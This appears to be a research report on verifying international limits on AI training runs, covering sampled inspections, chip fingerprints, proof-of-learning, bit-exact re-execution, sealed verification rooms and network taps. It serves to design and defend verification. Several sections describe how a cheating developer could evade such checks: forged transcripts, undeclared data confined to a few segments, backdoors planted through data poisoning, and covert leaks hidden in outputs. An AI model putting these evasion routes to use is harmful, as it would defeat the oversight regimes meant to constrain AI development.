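A verifier can often reach a required probability without checking everything. Suppose the prover has falsified a fraction f of its records, and the verifier picks records at random. Each check misses the falsified part with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching the falsification at least once is

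1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of records are falsified (f = 1%), the chance that 300 checks (k = 300) miss them all is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the checks catch the falsification about 95% of the time. The result is the same whether the prover holds 100,000 records or 100 million. The table combines the formula with the deterrence condition.

| Gain from cheating | Detection probability needed | Random checks to reach it, if 1% is false |
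|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the loss | 20% | 23 |
| Equal to the loss | 50% | 69 |
| 4 times the loss | 80% | 161 |
| 19 times the loss | 95% | 299 |
| 99 times the loss | 99% | 459 |

The number of checks needed rises much faster as the violation gets smaller. Catching a falsification of 0.1% with 95% probability takes about 3,000 checks, and 300 checks would catch one of 0.01% only about 3% of the time. The size of the smallest violation that matters therefore has a large effect on how much checking the whole system needs. Cankaya leaves open how large a covert run would have to be to matter. That size will also change over time, because better training methods get more out of the same computation.

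The formula assumes the verifier picks records at random. The prover must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. Otherwise, it can falsify only the records that won't be checked. Avenhaus gives an example from Munich, where ticket inspections brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time.

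The checks must also be independent. Suppose a run has a million records and the falsified 1% sits in one continuous block. A verifier that examined 300 neighboring records instead of 300 scattered ones would have only about a 1% chance of including a false record. Each check must also reliably detect falsification in the record it examines. If it does so only half the time, 300 scattered checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%, which is slightly too low to deter a cheater with G = 4L.

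The same reasoning applies to chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each AI chip save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days, and that inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. If an owner of 100,000 H100 chips completed a training run of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, the run would use about 990 chips, or 1% of the total, and about 95% of those would save at least one fingerprint. Each chip inspection would then have a 0.94% chance of finding evidence, so about 245 inspections a month would give a 90% chance of detection. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would use so many of the chips that Shavit estimates about 60 inspections a year would be enough.

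Searching the whole world takes more work. Shavit estimates that 232,000 chip inspections a year could catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The workload grows with the number of chips in the world, and inspectors can only sample chips they know exist.

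Shavit's method can also miss runs just above the limit. A fingerprint from the permitted part of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. The method therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the threshold. To reliably detect runs of 10^26 FLOP, a treaty would have to set the inspectors' threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How much time the verifier has

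The time available depends on how fast a hidden cluster can finish its run. The table extends the earlier calculation for 10,000 H100 chips to a smaller cluster and a smaller run. The last column assumes the chips always run at peak speed. No real cluster would achieve this, but a cautious verifier can use the resulting time as a lower bound.

| Hidden cluster | Size of run | Time at 40% of peak | Time at peak |
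|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 116 days |
| 1,000 chips | 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 chips | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 chips | 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 116 days |

A cheater can start a run the day after an inspection, so the wait for the next inspection, the analysis of its results and the governments' response must all fit into the time the run takes. Suppose inspectors count chips to check for missing ones, analysis takes 30 days and governments need another 60 to act. If a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips takes 289 days, the longest safe interval between inspections is 289 − 90 = 199 days, and two inspections a year would be just enough. If the chips are assumed to run at peak speed, the longest safe interval is only 26 days.

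With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the same cluster of 10,000 hidden chips would finish in 29 days, long before governments could respond. No schedule of periodic inspections would meet Nitze's test of detection in time to respond. The verifier would need either continuous monitoring and a much faster response, or a way to stop anyone from assembling such a cluster. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take much longer, so yearly inspections would be ample for a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

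These intervals assume that every inspection succeeds. If each one has only a 50% chance of noticing the missing chips, the verifier needs three to exceed an 80% chance of detection. All three must fit into the 199 days, so the interval shrinks to about 66 days. Faster chips also shorten it. At the peak speed Reflection gives for the chips that trained Beam, 10,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 129 days at 40% utilization. The interval could then be at most 39 days, even if every inspection succeeds.

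Inspecting at unpredictable times can partly make up for delays in detection. Avenhaus considers a site where a thorough inspection at the end of each year always finds any violation, and where the cheater's gain grows steadily until then. With no other inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. One reliable inspection halfway through the year cuts the required penalty to half a year's gain. If the verifier instead randomizes the date optimally and the inspected party cannot tell when the inspection takes place, the required penalty falls to about 37% of a year's gain.

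It is less clear whether gains from training build up steadily. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes models in which every day of delay makes things worse from models with a single deadline. A limit on total FLOP resembles a deadline, but the developer can use an intermediate checkpoint before the run is complete, so a verifier that treats reaching the limit as the only deadline may still act too late.

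An inspection schedule that is adequate when a treaty begins can also become inadequate while everybody complies. In Gan's example, computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but it would need only 8.6 months if it began cheating after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring has to become more intensive as this time shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to nearly 32 months, while a two-month delay in responding cuts it to about 11. These figures depend on Gan's chosen values, but any treaty with a fixed inspection interval would face the same problem if the parties' computing capacity kept growing.

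### False alarms

A test that looks accurate can produce many false alarms when a verifier uses it often. Suppose the verifier tests 200 data centers every day for undeclared training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That makes 73,000 tests a year and about 730 false alarms, or two a day. Now suppose one site cheats for 30 days and the test flags it on 90% of those days. Only 27 of the year's more than 750 alarms would be real, or less than 4%.

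Testing more often produces more false alarms. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) allow a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window of power readings. At 200 sites, that would mean 576 false alarms a day, so they also combine the windows into one verdict on a whole run, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

In the daily example, the verifier could wait for three alarms in a row at the same site before acting. If false alarms are independent, three in a row happen by chance about once in a million tries, or roughly once every 14 years across all 200 sites. The cheating site would still almost certainly trigger the rule within its 30 days, though the rule adds at least two days of delay. But some false alarms have lasting causes. Kimpson and colleagues point out that lawful work such as bulk evaluation of a model can have the same regular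 rhythm as training, so a site doing that work might set off the alarm every day.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer guarantees a quiet life. If each false accusation costs an honest party F and happens with probability a, Avenhaus's condition becomes

p > (G + a × F) ÷ (G + L)

The effect is usually small. For example, with G = 4L, F = L/2 and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the required detection probability rises from 80% to 82%.

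The effect on the verifier may be more serious. If everyone is honest, every alarm is false, and the verifier is tempted to stop inspecting. Once it stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that the verifier can avoid this cycle by publicly committing to a testing policy in advance. This is a good reason to write the schedule and the alarm threshold into a treaty instead of leaving them to each year's budget.

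### Malfunction or cheating

Even a correct alarm may not show that anyone cheated. A prover's records may fail to match its earlier commitment because of deliberate evasion, a memory error or a fault in the checking software. Cankaya regards this ambiguity as a serious problem for covert security. A cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection. But a verifier that treats every fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement.

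Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly before anyone relies on it, so that both sides know its usual faults. They would also agree in advance on a procedure that starts with limited disclosure and moves to deeper investigation until they establish either an error or deliberate cheating. They would set a limit on faults and investigate if either side exceeded it. The limit is necessary partly because the verifier could make its own equipment fail deliberately, and each such fault could leak a small amount of secret information.

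The procedure must also deal with a prover that stops cooperating when it is about to fail a check. Asharov and Orlandi solve the cryptographic version of this problem by making the prover hand over sealed answers to every possible challenge before it knows which answer the verifier will open. A state can still refuse to admit inspectors. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, but that works only if the parties have agreed on which refusals are legitimate.

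Agreed procedures are a sensible but so far incomplete reply to the objection. Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve, calling it partly a political question, and asks what could be borrowed from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The quality of investigations affects the chance of punishment. Suppose 300 random checks detect a falsification 95% of the time, but investigators can attribute only 60% of detected cases to deliberate cheating and the rest go unpunished. The cheater then faces a 57% chance of punishment, well below the 80% needed when G = 4L. More checks could never raise that chance above 60%, so spending on better investigation would deter cheating more than spending on more samples.

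Investigation also takes time. In the example of 10,000 hidden chips and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, each extra week of dispute shortens the safe inspection interval by a week. If the chips run at peak speed, a dispute that lasts a month longer than planned would leave no safe interval.

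## Checking a declared run by re-running parts of it

A random check is useful only if the verifier can recognize a false record. The most direct way to test a declared training run is to re-run a sampled part of it. Each checkpoint follows from the previous checkpoint, the code and the data used in between, so a false checkpoint should not match the one the re-run produces. Repeating entire runs would give the firmest answer, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing so would need as much computing power for audits as every developer combined.

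### From a chip to its transcript

Shavit first proposed enforcing rules on AI training this way in 2023, using chips that log fingerprints of the weights in their memory. To log a fingerprint, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly pauses the chip's work. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each fingerprint covers only a fragment of the weights. The firmware either stores the fingerprint on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

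The verifier then draws chips at random from a directory that records who owns every AI chip. Inspectors visit the data center, or the owner ships the servers to a neutral site. The inspectors check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold it, and they read the stored fingerprints. They also look for signs of tampering, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections but would find it hard to hide the physical damage.

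Finally, the owner must produce a training transcript that leads to each fragment. The verifier re-runs part of the transcript on a computer cluster that both sides trust, then checks whether the resulting weights contain the fragment. A match ties the transcript to a real machine, which the transcript alone cannot do. The verifier can then use the transcript to see how much compute and what data the run used, and compare these with the rules.

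The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year.

| Size of run | One owner with 1,000 chips | One owner with 100,000 chips | Ten million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

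These figures assume H100 chips working at peak speed, one snapshot per chip every ten days, and a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. "Too few chips" means the owner could not finish the run within a year. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps a cheater, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to even 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. However, several firms could each lend a few chips to a joint run. An international verifier would have to guard against this by sampling the whole world's stock, as in the last column.

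Some AI chips are used for climate modeling or other scientific work, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Until there is one, owners will need exemptions for some of their chips, and the guarantee will cover only the others. Owners must also keep transcripts of their small runs, since a fragment of weights does not show how large its run was. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that the logging needs one to five more years of development.

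The last and hardest step is showing that a transcript is the original, a problem Shavit defined but left unsolved. A prover that has carried out a forbidden run knows its true history and might use a second run's worth of computing to fabricate a history that appears to follow the rules.

### What counts as a match

Shavit built on a method from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). They originally designed it so that the owner of a stolen model could prove that it had trained the model, and so that a customer could check work it had paid others to do.

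In this method, the prover saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each step, a fingerprint of those examples, and the settings. It encrypts the package so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it, preferably with a date. The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover says they were random, they should have the statistical pattern that the declared random procedure produces. If the run began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to a random start. The verifier then loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the recorded examples, and measures the distance between its weights and the reported ones. It accepts the segment if the distance is below a tolerance set in advance.

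Choi and colleagues use a version of this test that takes account of how much training the segment contains. Call the starting weights W₀, the reported result W₁ and the verifier's own result W₁′, and write |A − B| for the distance between two sets of weights. The segment passes if

|W₁′ − W₁| ÷ ½(|W₁′ − W₀| + |W₁ − W₀|) < ε

The ratio is the disagreement between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved. Honest runs fail if the threshold ε is too small, and false ones pass if it is too large.

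Other researchers soon showed that forged transcripts could pass the original tests. Jia and colleagues had assumed that a cheater would want to use less computing power than an honest trainer. That assumption fits a thief but not a government hiding a forbidden run. The early version also gave the prover a lot of freedom, which most later fixes have reduced.

One repair changes how the verifier chooses which segments to re-run. Jia and colleagues had it choose those with the largest changes in the weights, where they expected a forger's errors to show. *SciCheck* instead chooses segments at random, using a number generated only after the prover has committed to its checkpoints, such as one from the next block of a blockchain.

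Choi and colleagues restrict the prover's choice of starting weights and data order by deriving both from a random seed. The seed depends on the fingerprints of every item in the dataset and on a short number that the prover picks, which lets it run more than one experiment. Changing a single bit of one item produces a completely different order, so the prover cannot see where training leads and then arrange a dataset to fit. Choi and colleagues argue that getting around this may be prohibitively hard, but they have not proved it.

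In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) then tested several such methods against a cheater who knew the verifier's rules. The cheater defeated both proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' memorization tests in at least one setting. Su and colleagues' own method compares gradients, the raw corrections that training computes before it adjusts the weights, because the processing between those two steps can mask a deviation. Neither the same cheater nor any of four simpler kinds of cheating, such as skipping part of the data, succeeded against it. The experiments cover only post-training and exclude deviations too small to show in the gradients.

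The evidence for all these defenses comes mainly from experiments with known attacks, so a new attack could still defeat them. Baker and colleagues list tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem.

### Used, nothing else used, and acceptable

A verifier may want to know that the prover used a certain dataset, that it used nothing else, or that the data's content is acceptable. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

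The first claim matters when, for example, a developer says it included examples of safe behavior. Choi and colleagues test it by comparing the model's error on the declared items with its error on similar items kept out of training. Because a model briefly memorizes the data it has just trained on, the gap is widest at the checkpoint saved right after training on the items, and then it fades. If the declared items show no such peak, the developer probably skipped them or invented the checkpoint.

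This test only requires running the model, which takes less compute than training it. The verifier can therefore test every segment with 1% of its data, using about 1.3% of the compute of the original training. Choi and colleagues tried the test on a model with 124 million parameters and on public checkpoints of other models with up to a billion. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

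Memorization tests cannot rule out undeclared data, because the verifier cannot test for items it does not know about. Re-running a segment can reveal such data, which changes the weights, but only if the prover added some in that segment. A large addition may also cause an unusually big jump between checkpoints. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected. This gap is serious because, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

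*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) narrows this gap by recording every update to the weights. The software fingerprints the data and the state of the model before and after each update and links the records in a chain. A verifier can check whether a given item was in the training data. The software also replays about 1% of the updates. On a model with 100 million parameters, it caught nearly every addition, removal or substitution of data on the scale that earlier research linked to successful poisoning. On a model with two billion parameters, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

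Those tests spread the changes evenly through the run. If a cheater confined undeclared data to ten updates, replaying 1% of updates would miss all ten about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The practical version also depends on a concealed program that runs on the prover's own machine and supposedly cannot be altered by the prover. Liu and Sharma built the system for a public leaderboard of research models, where such a program may be good enough. It would be a weak safeguard against a state that owns the machine.

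To check the third claim, about content, the verifier should search all of the data and not just a sample, because forbidden material may be rare. This need not take much compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a screening model with 100 million parameters needs 2 × 10^8 operations per token. Training Beam took about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so screening everything would add only about 0.14% to the training compute. The hard part is defining what is unacceptable and recognizing it when a developer has disguised it. Re-execution helps by showing that the files being searched are the ones used to train the model.

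### Why repeated training gives different numbers

A verifier that repeats a computation honestly will usually get slightly different weights, because computers round. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition depends on the chip model, the software and how many inputs the chip processes together.

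The differences can become large. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a seven-billion-parameter model in which such changes alone shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. In training, each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one, so two runs of the same code on the same data gradually diverge.

A tolerance allows for the drift, but it also produces false alarms. When Su and colleagues reused one tolerance across different datasets, settings and chips, honest work failed the check 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst. If those rates applied independently to each of 300 sampled segments, an honest developer would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate and a 96% chance at the worst rate.

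The tolerance also gives a cheater room to hide small changes. Both problems would disappear if the verifier could reproduce the results bit for bit, because any difference would then mean the record was wrong.

### Bit-exact re-execution

Exact reproduction was already possible for inference, the use of a finished model, in 2025, when the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that additions always happened in the same order. This reduced speed by about 20%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) showed that such changes are often unnecessary. Cankaya ran two common inference programs without modification on several types of Nvidia chip. The results were identical to the last bit whenever the chip model, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the number of requests processed together stayed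 the same. The content of the other requests made no difference. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software lets parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared. A verifier could therefore check a claim without owning the prover's type of chip, and an unreported change to the hardware or software would often show up in the rounding. Cankaya's figures imply that daily checks on a large service would need about 30 to 2,750 server processors, depending on text length and sample size. This estimate includes a tenfold allowance for the slowness of imitation.

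Cankaya did not test training, which also computes gradients and combines them across many chips. Some widely used software does this in an unpredictable order. Deterministic replacements exist, and developers of frontier models already prefer them because they make training more stable. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the Chinese company DeepSeek made all the training software for its V4 model deterministic. DeepSeek reports that this slowed the software very little.

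Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a small model, Open-1B, so that anyone can replay a training step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same bits. They call this matching of results across different machines reproducibility, and distinguish it from determinism, where the same machine always gives the same result. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of every addition and of the data, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and published a fingerprint of every step. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run this way, so they propose that many people each certify a few steps.

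Open-1B shows that bit-exact re-execution can cover a whole training run, but training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software, and nearly seven times slower with every step fingerprinted. Shavit expected developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and a fivefold slowdown far exceeds both. The run also used only about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/26,000 of a 10^26 FLOP run.

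Determinism alone would probably be enough for verification between states, because results don't have to agree across different hardware if the verifier's cluster has the same chips and software as the prover's. The parties would need to build such a cluster and keep it up to date, which could be difficult if the prover trains on chips of its own design.

Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of re-execution, because the model generates its own training data. Choi and colleagues say their seed method does not apply here, since nobody can fingerprint the data before the run begins. The prover could instead commit to each batch of attempts as the model produces it. The verifier would check a sample of the attempts by exact inference, then use the recorded attempts as data when re-running the weight updates. For Beam, the inference check would cover most of the chips, because several chips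 generated attempts for every one that updated weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab and an open-source project have already made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

### What one large run would cost

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed lasts 289 days. In this example, each checkpoint takes up 7.7 terabytes, like Beam's, and the verifier has 1,000 H100s working at the same efficiency. The verifier re-runs 300 random segments, enough for a 95% chance of catching a 1% falsification.

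| Time between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage if the developer keeps all | Share of the run repeated | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1,156 | 8.9 petabytes | 26% | 750 days |
| 1 hour | 6,936 | 53 petabytes | 4.3% | 125 days |
| 10 minutes | 41,616 | 320 petabytes | 0.7% | 21 days |

Saving checkpoints more often makes each segment shorter, so repeating it takes less computation, but storage grows in proportion to how often checkpoints are saved. If each checkpoint fills one large hard drive, saving hourly would take nearly 7,000 drives, and saving every ten minutes more than 41,000. If training is not deterministic, rounding errors accumulate over long segments, and the verifier may have to loosen its tolerance. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, Su and colleagues still detected every attack they tried, and they cut storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving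 every step. Their checks increased the computation by 14.3%.

*SciCheck* describes a way to avoid most of the storage. The prover commits to a group of checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. In *SciCheck*, this happens after each full pass through the dataset. A frontier run may go through most of its data only once, so a daily cycle would suit it better.

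With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the developer would store at most one day's worth of checkpoints, about 1.1 petabytes, plus 2.3 petabytes for the 300 drawn segments and a little more for the weights at the end of each. The total is about 1% of the 320 petabytes in the table. The verifier would draw roughly one segment a day and repeat it in 100 minutes. The verifier could also discover a false record within days, while there was still time to stop the run.

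Deleting checkpoints makes it harder to investigate a suspicious result later. The parties could agree to keep one extra checkpoint per day, which would add 2.2 petabytes. If training is deterministic, the developer can rebuild any deleted checkpoint from the last one it kept before that point, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

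On these assumptions, the cost of re-execution should not stop a frontier developer from accepting it. The main weakness is that sampling can easily miss a small violation. Even one percent of this run is almost three days of work by 10,000 chips, and a prover that falsified only ten of the 41,616 segments would pass all 300 checks about 93% of the time. Sampled re-execution therefore suits rules about the size of a run or the bulk of its data, but gives little assurance about rules that a handful of documents could break.

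### The least a transcript must contain

Even the best re-execution is pointless if the transcript leaves out something the verifier needs. The table lists the minimum.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Dated commitments to all the other items, made before the verifier draws its sample | The prover can write the record to fit the checks |
| The random seed for the starting weights, or a checked transcript of the model the run started from | Undeclared training can come before the declared run |
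| Exact code and settings, software versions, chip models and the division of work among chips | The verifier cannot tell rounding from cheating |
| The data in the order of use, including anything the model generated for its own training | The verifier can neither repeat a step nor search the data |
| Complete checkpoints at agreed intervals | The verifier cannot restart the run from the middle |
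| Every restart, discarded stretch and branch, and any other model that helped train this one | A gap in the record can hide other work |

A complete checkpoint includes the weights, the optimizer state (the training software's running record of recent gradients), the state of the random-number generator, and the current position in the data. The weights alone are enough to run a model, but a verifier that restarted training from them would get different results from the prover's, even if both were honest.

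The developer of a deterministic run can reconstruct many of these items afterwards, but it cannot backdate a commitment. Fingerprints take up almost no space, and Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies voluntarily publish them for their large runs. Any run that finishes without them will be much harder to verify later, whatever rules governments adopt.

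## Prototypes that check a run without revealing it

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier has to load the developer's weights, code and data, which are usually its most valuable secrets. Engineers have proposed two ways to avoid handing them over. In one, computers in a sealed room repeat the sampled work and release only a verdict. In the other, the prover supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Most of these designs have not been built. By late 2026 engineers were testing parts of the sealed-room approach on real servers, and one working program could prove which model had produced a reply, but nobody had verified a large training run without exposing its secrets.

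### Recording everything and checking a sample

Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, which applies the covert-adversary model to AI, also contains a detailed design for a sealed room. The system would record all traffic in and out of a group of AI servers and check random samples afterwards. It needs no new AI chips, so operators could add it to existing data centers. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to attract corrections.

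The design depends on physical security. The servers are inside a guarded perimeter, with sensors to detect radio or sound signals that could carry data out without a cable. Every cable that crosses the perimeter runs through a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the cable's traffic.

A customer's request to a model and the model's reply cross the tap in a long stream, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap cuts the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a fingerprint of each group. Its circuits can be very simple because it does not interpret the contents. The tap sends the fingerprints, which serve as commitments, to the verifier over an optical fiber. A splitter on that fiber gives the prover a copy, and the prover recomputes the fingerprints from its own records to confirm that the tap sent nothing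 else.

The prover keeps the plaintext (the readable data behind the fingerprints) and never has to send it out of the building. It also writes a manifest that labels each stretch of traffic, for example as a reply to a customer or a file download.

Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into an isolated room at the data center. The prover supplies the matching plaintext. Computers in the room check the plaintext against the fingerprints and the manifest, then re-execute the claimed computation. They also check for compliance with the agreed rules, for instance that the chips were running an approved model and not training a new one. They then release an answer in a format both sides agreed on in advance. If they find no problem, the answer can be just the list of fingerprints they checked.

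A prover that cannot produce the matching plaintext fails the check. If re-execution gives a different result, the parties have to investigate. The design therefore depends on re-execution being exact, which Cankaya's tests on Nvidia chips support for inference. As long as the prover keeps its records, the verifier can also recheck old samples with better software, so a cheater who passes now could still be caught later.

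Training is harder to monitor this way than customer requests. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so the perimeter around them can be small. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so either the perimeter must enclose the whole cluster or taps must go on the much busier cables inside it. Taps on the cables to storage would be especially useful because they would record which data the chips read and which checkpoints they saved. Those records would tie a training transcript to real machines, as Shavit's on-chip fingerprints were meant to do, but without adding functions to the chips.

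Cankaya wants enough evidence to identify every forward pass (a single passage of data through a model), because totals such as training FLOP show little about which models a prover runs or what people use them for. This goal is demanding, since much of the traffic in a data center has nothing to do with running models, and Cankaya leaves open whether a prover could explain all of it. Coarser records would probably be enough for a treaty that only capped the size of training runs.

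### A room without a shared chip

Neither side has reason to trust the other's computers, since the prover's could falsify the check and the verifier's could leak the prover's secrets. A chip that both sides accepted as safe would solve the problem, but Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for rival states to agree on one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a flaw in a chip that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal. Nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

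The design avoids the need for such a chip by putting at least three small clusters in the room. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. The clusters use different hardware and software from different suppliers. Each receives the same inputs, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters' outputs agree.

If the verifier's cluster tried to send out part of the weights, its output would differ from the others, so nothing would leave the room. If the prover's cluster approved a forbidden run, the disagreement would block the approval and trigger an investigation. A cheater could defeat the arrangement only by making all the clusters fail in the same way at the same time.

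Both sides still have to trust some of the equipment, but those parts contain no chips. The simplest fiber splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which each side can examine under a microscope. Other passive optical parts let light travel in only one direction. If a proper inspection would destroy a part, technicians could remove it at short notice, send it to a laboratory and install a spare.

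Speed is another difficulty, because a computer simple enough to trust is far too slow to run a large model. Cankaya's solution is to have a small trusted computer supervise a fast, untrusted one. The trusted computer sends the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer so that the fast machine cannot copy it. The trusted computer then compares the fast machine's answer with the claimed one.

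CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, is a precedent from arms control. It analyzes radiation readings on simple hardware and shows inspectors only whether a warhead passes. This supports the idea of a room that releases only a verdict, but running a large AI model is far more complicated, so CIVET does not show that this particular room would be secure.

The prover takes the greater risk, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights and customer data. Cankaya allows practically no leakage to the verifier, since even a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, which makes intensive guarding practical. But giving every data center its own room adds places where secrets could leak, while a shared room would require the prover to move sensitive data between buildings. Cankaya has not settled how to install the equipment or supply it with power securely.

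### Limiting what leaves the data center

A prover might hide information in outgoing traffic that looks legitimate. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to fingerprint a cluster's traffic. To limit such hiding, it would overwrite the parts that nobody can check, such as arbitrary connection numbers, and send packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carried as little information as possible. A separate cluster would later check the fingerprinted contents by re-execution.

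Some of the overwritten numbers have to be random to protect the network from attack, but anyone who chose them alone could use them to send a message. The prover and the verifier therefore choose them together. Each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The result is random even if only one of them picked randomly.

Cankaya and colleagues have so far simulated the traffic processing in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built a device that cleans traffic at that higher speed, but it relies on a single trusted operator. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts.

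The main remaining leak is in the model's replies. If re-execution tolerates small rounding differences, each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the worst case is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in under three days. Exact re-execution could bring the leak rate close to zero, so the gateway's security depends heavily on solving the rounding problem.

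*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring such leaks instead of trying to eliminate them. A device controlled by the verifier records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the prover has to show how well a permitted computation predicts it from the recorded inputs. If that computation gives a token probability p, the unexplained information is

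log₂(1 ÷ p) bits

A token predicted with 50% probability leaves one bit unexplained, and one predicted with 99% probability leaves about 0.015 bits. The paper, which offers only a plan for a prototype, suggests three ways to keep the recomputation confidential. The prover could do it in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could do it in an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

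Negotiators can bargain over a leak limit measured in bits. For a one-terabyte model to take at least ten years to leak, the total rate would have to stay below about 25,000 bits per second, about 1/1,600 of the rate in the worst case above. At 1,000 bits per second, the transfer would take about 250 years. A verifier may therefore not need a perfectly sealed building to stop a prover from removing a large model.

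Small leaks could still carry short results out of the building, and neither design prevents hidden work inside it. A prover might keep a secretly trained model there and use it to answer a few important questions. Cankaya and colleagues say other checks on how the chips are used would have to cover this.

### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's target is a cost of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Installation should take weeks or months, not years. The available estimates are mainly for the taps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates their upfront cost as a share of the whole data center's cost. The last column applies these estimates to a $10 billion data center.

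| Where the taps go | What they record | Share of data center cost | Cost at a $10 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Requests, replies, commands and files that enter or leave | Under 0.01% | Under $1 million |
| Optical links inside | Samples of the traffic among chips, or between chips and storage | About 0.2–1.5% | $20–150 million |

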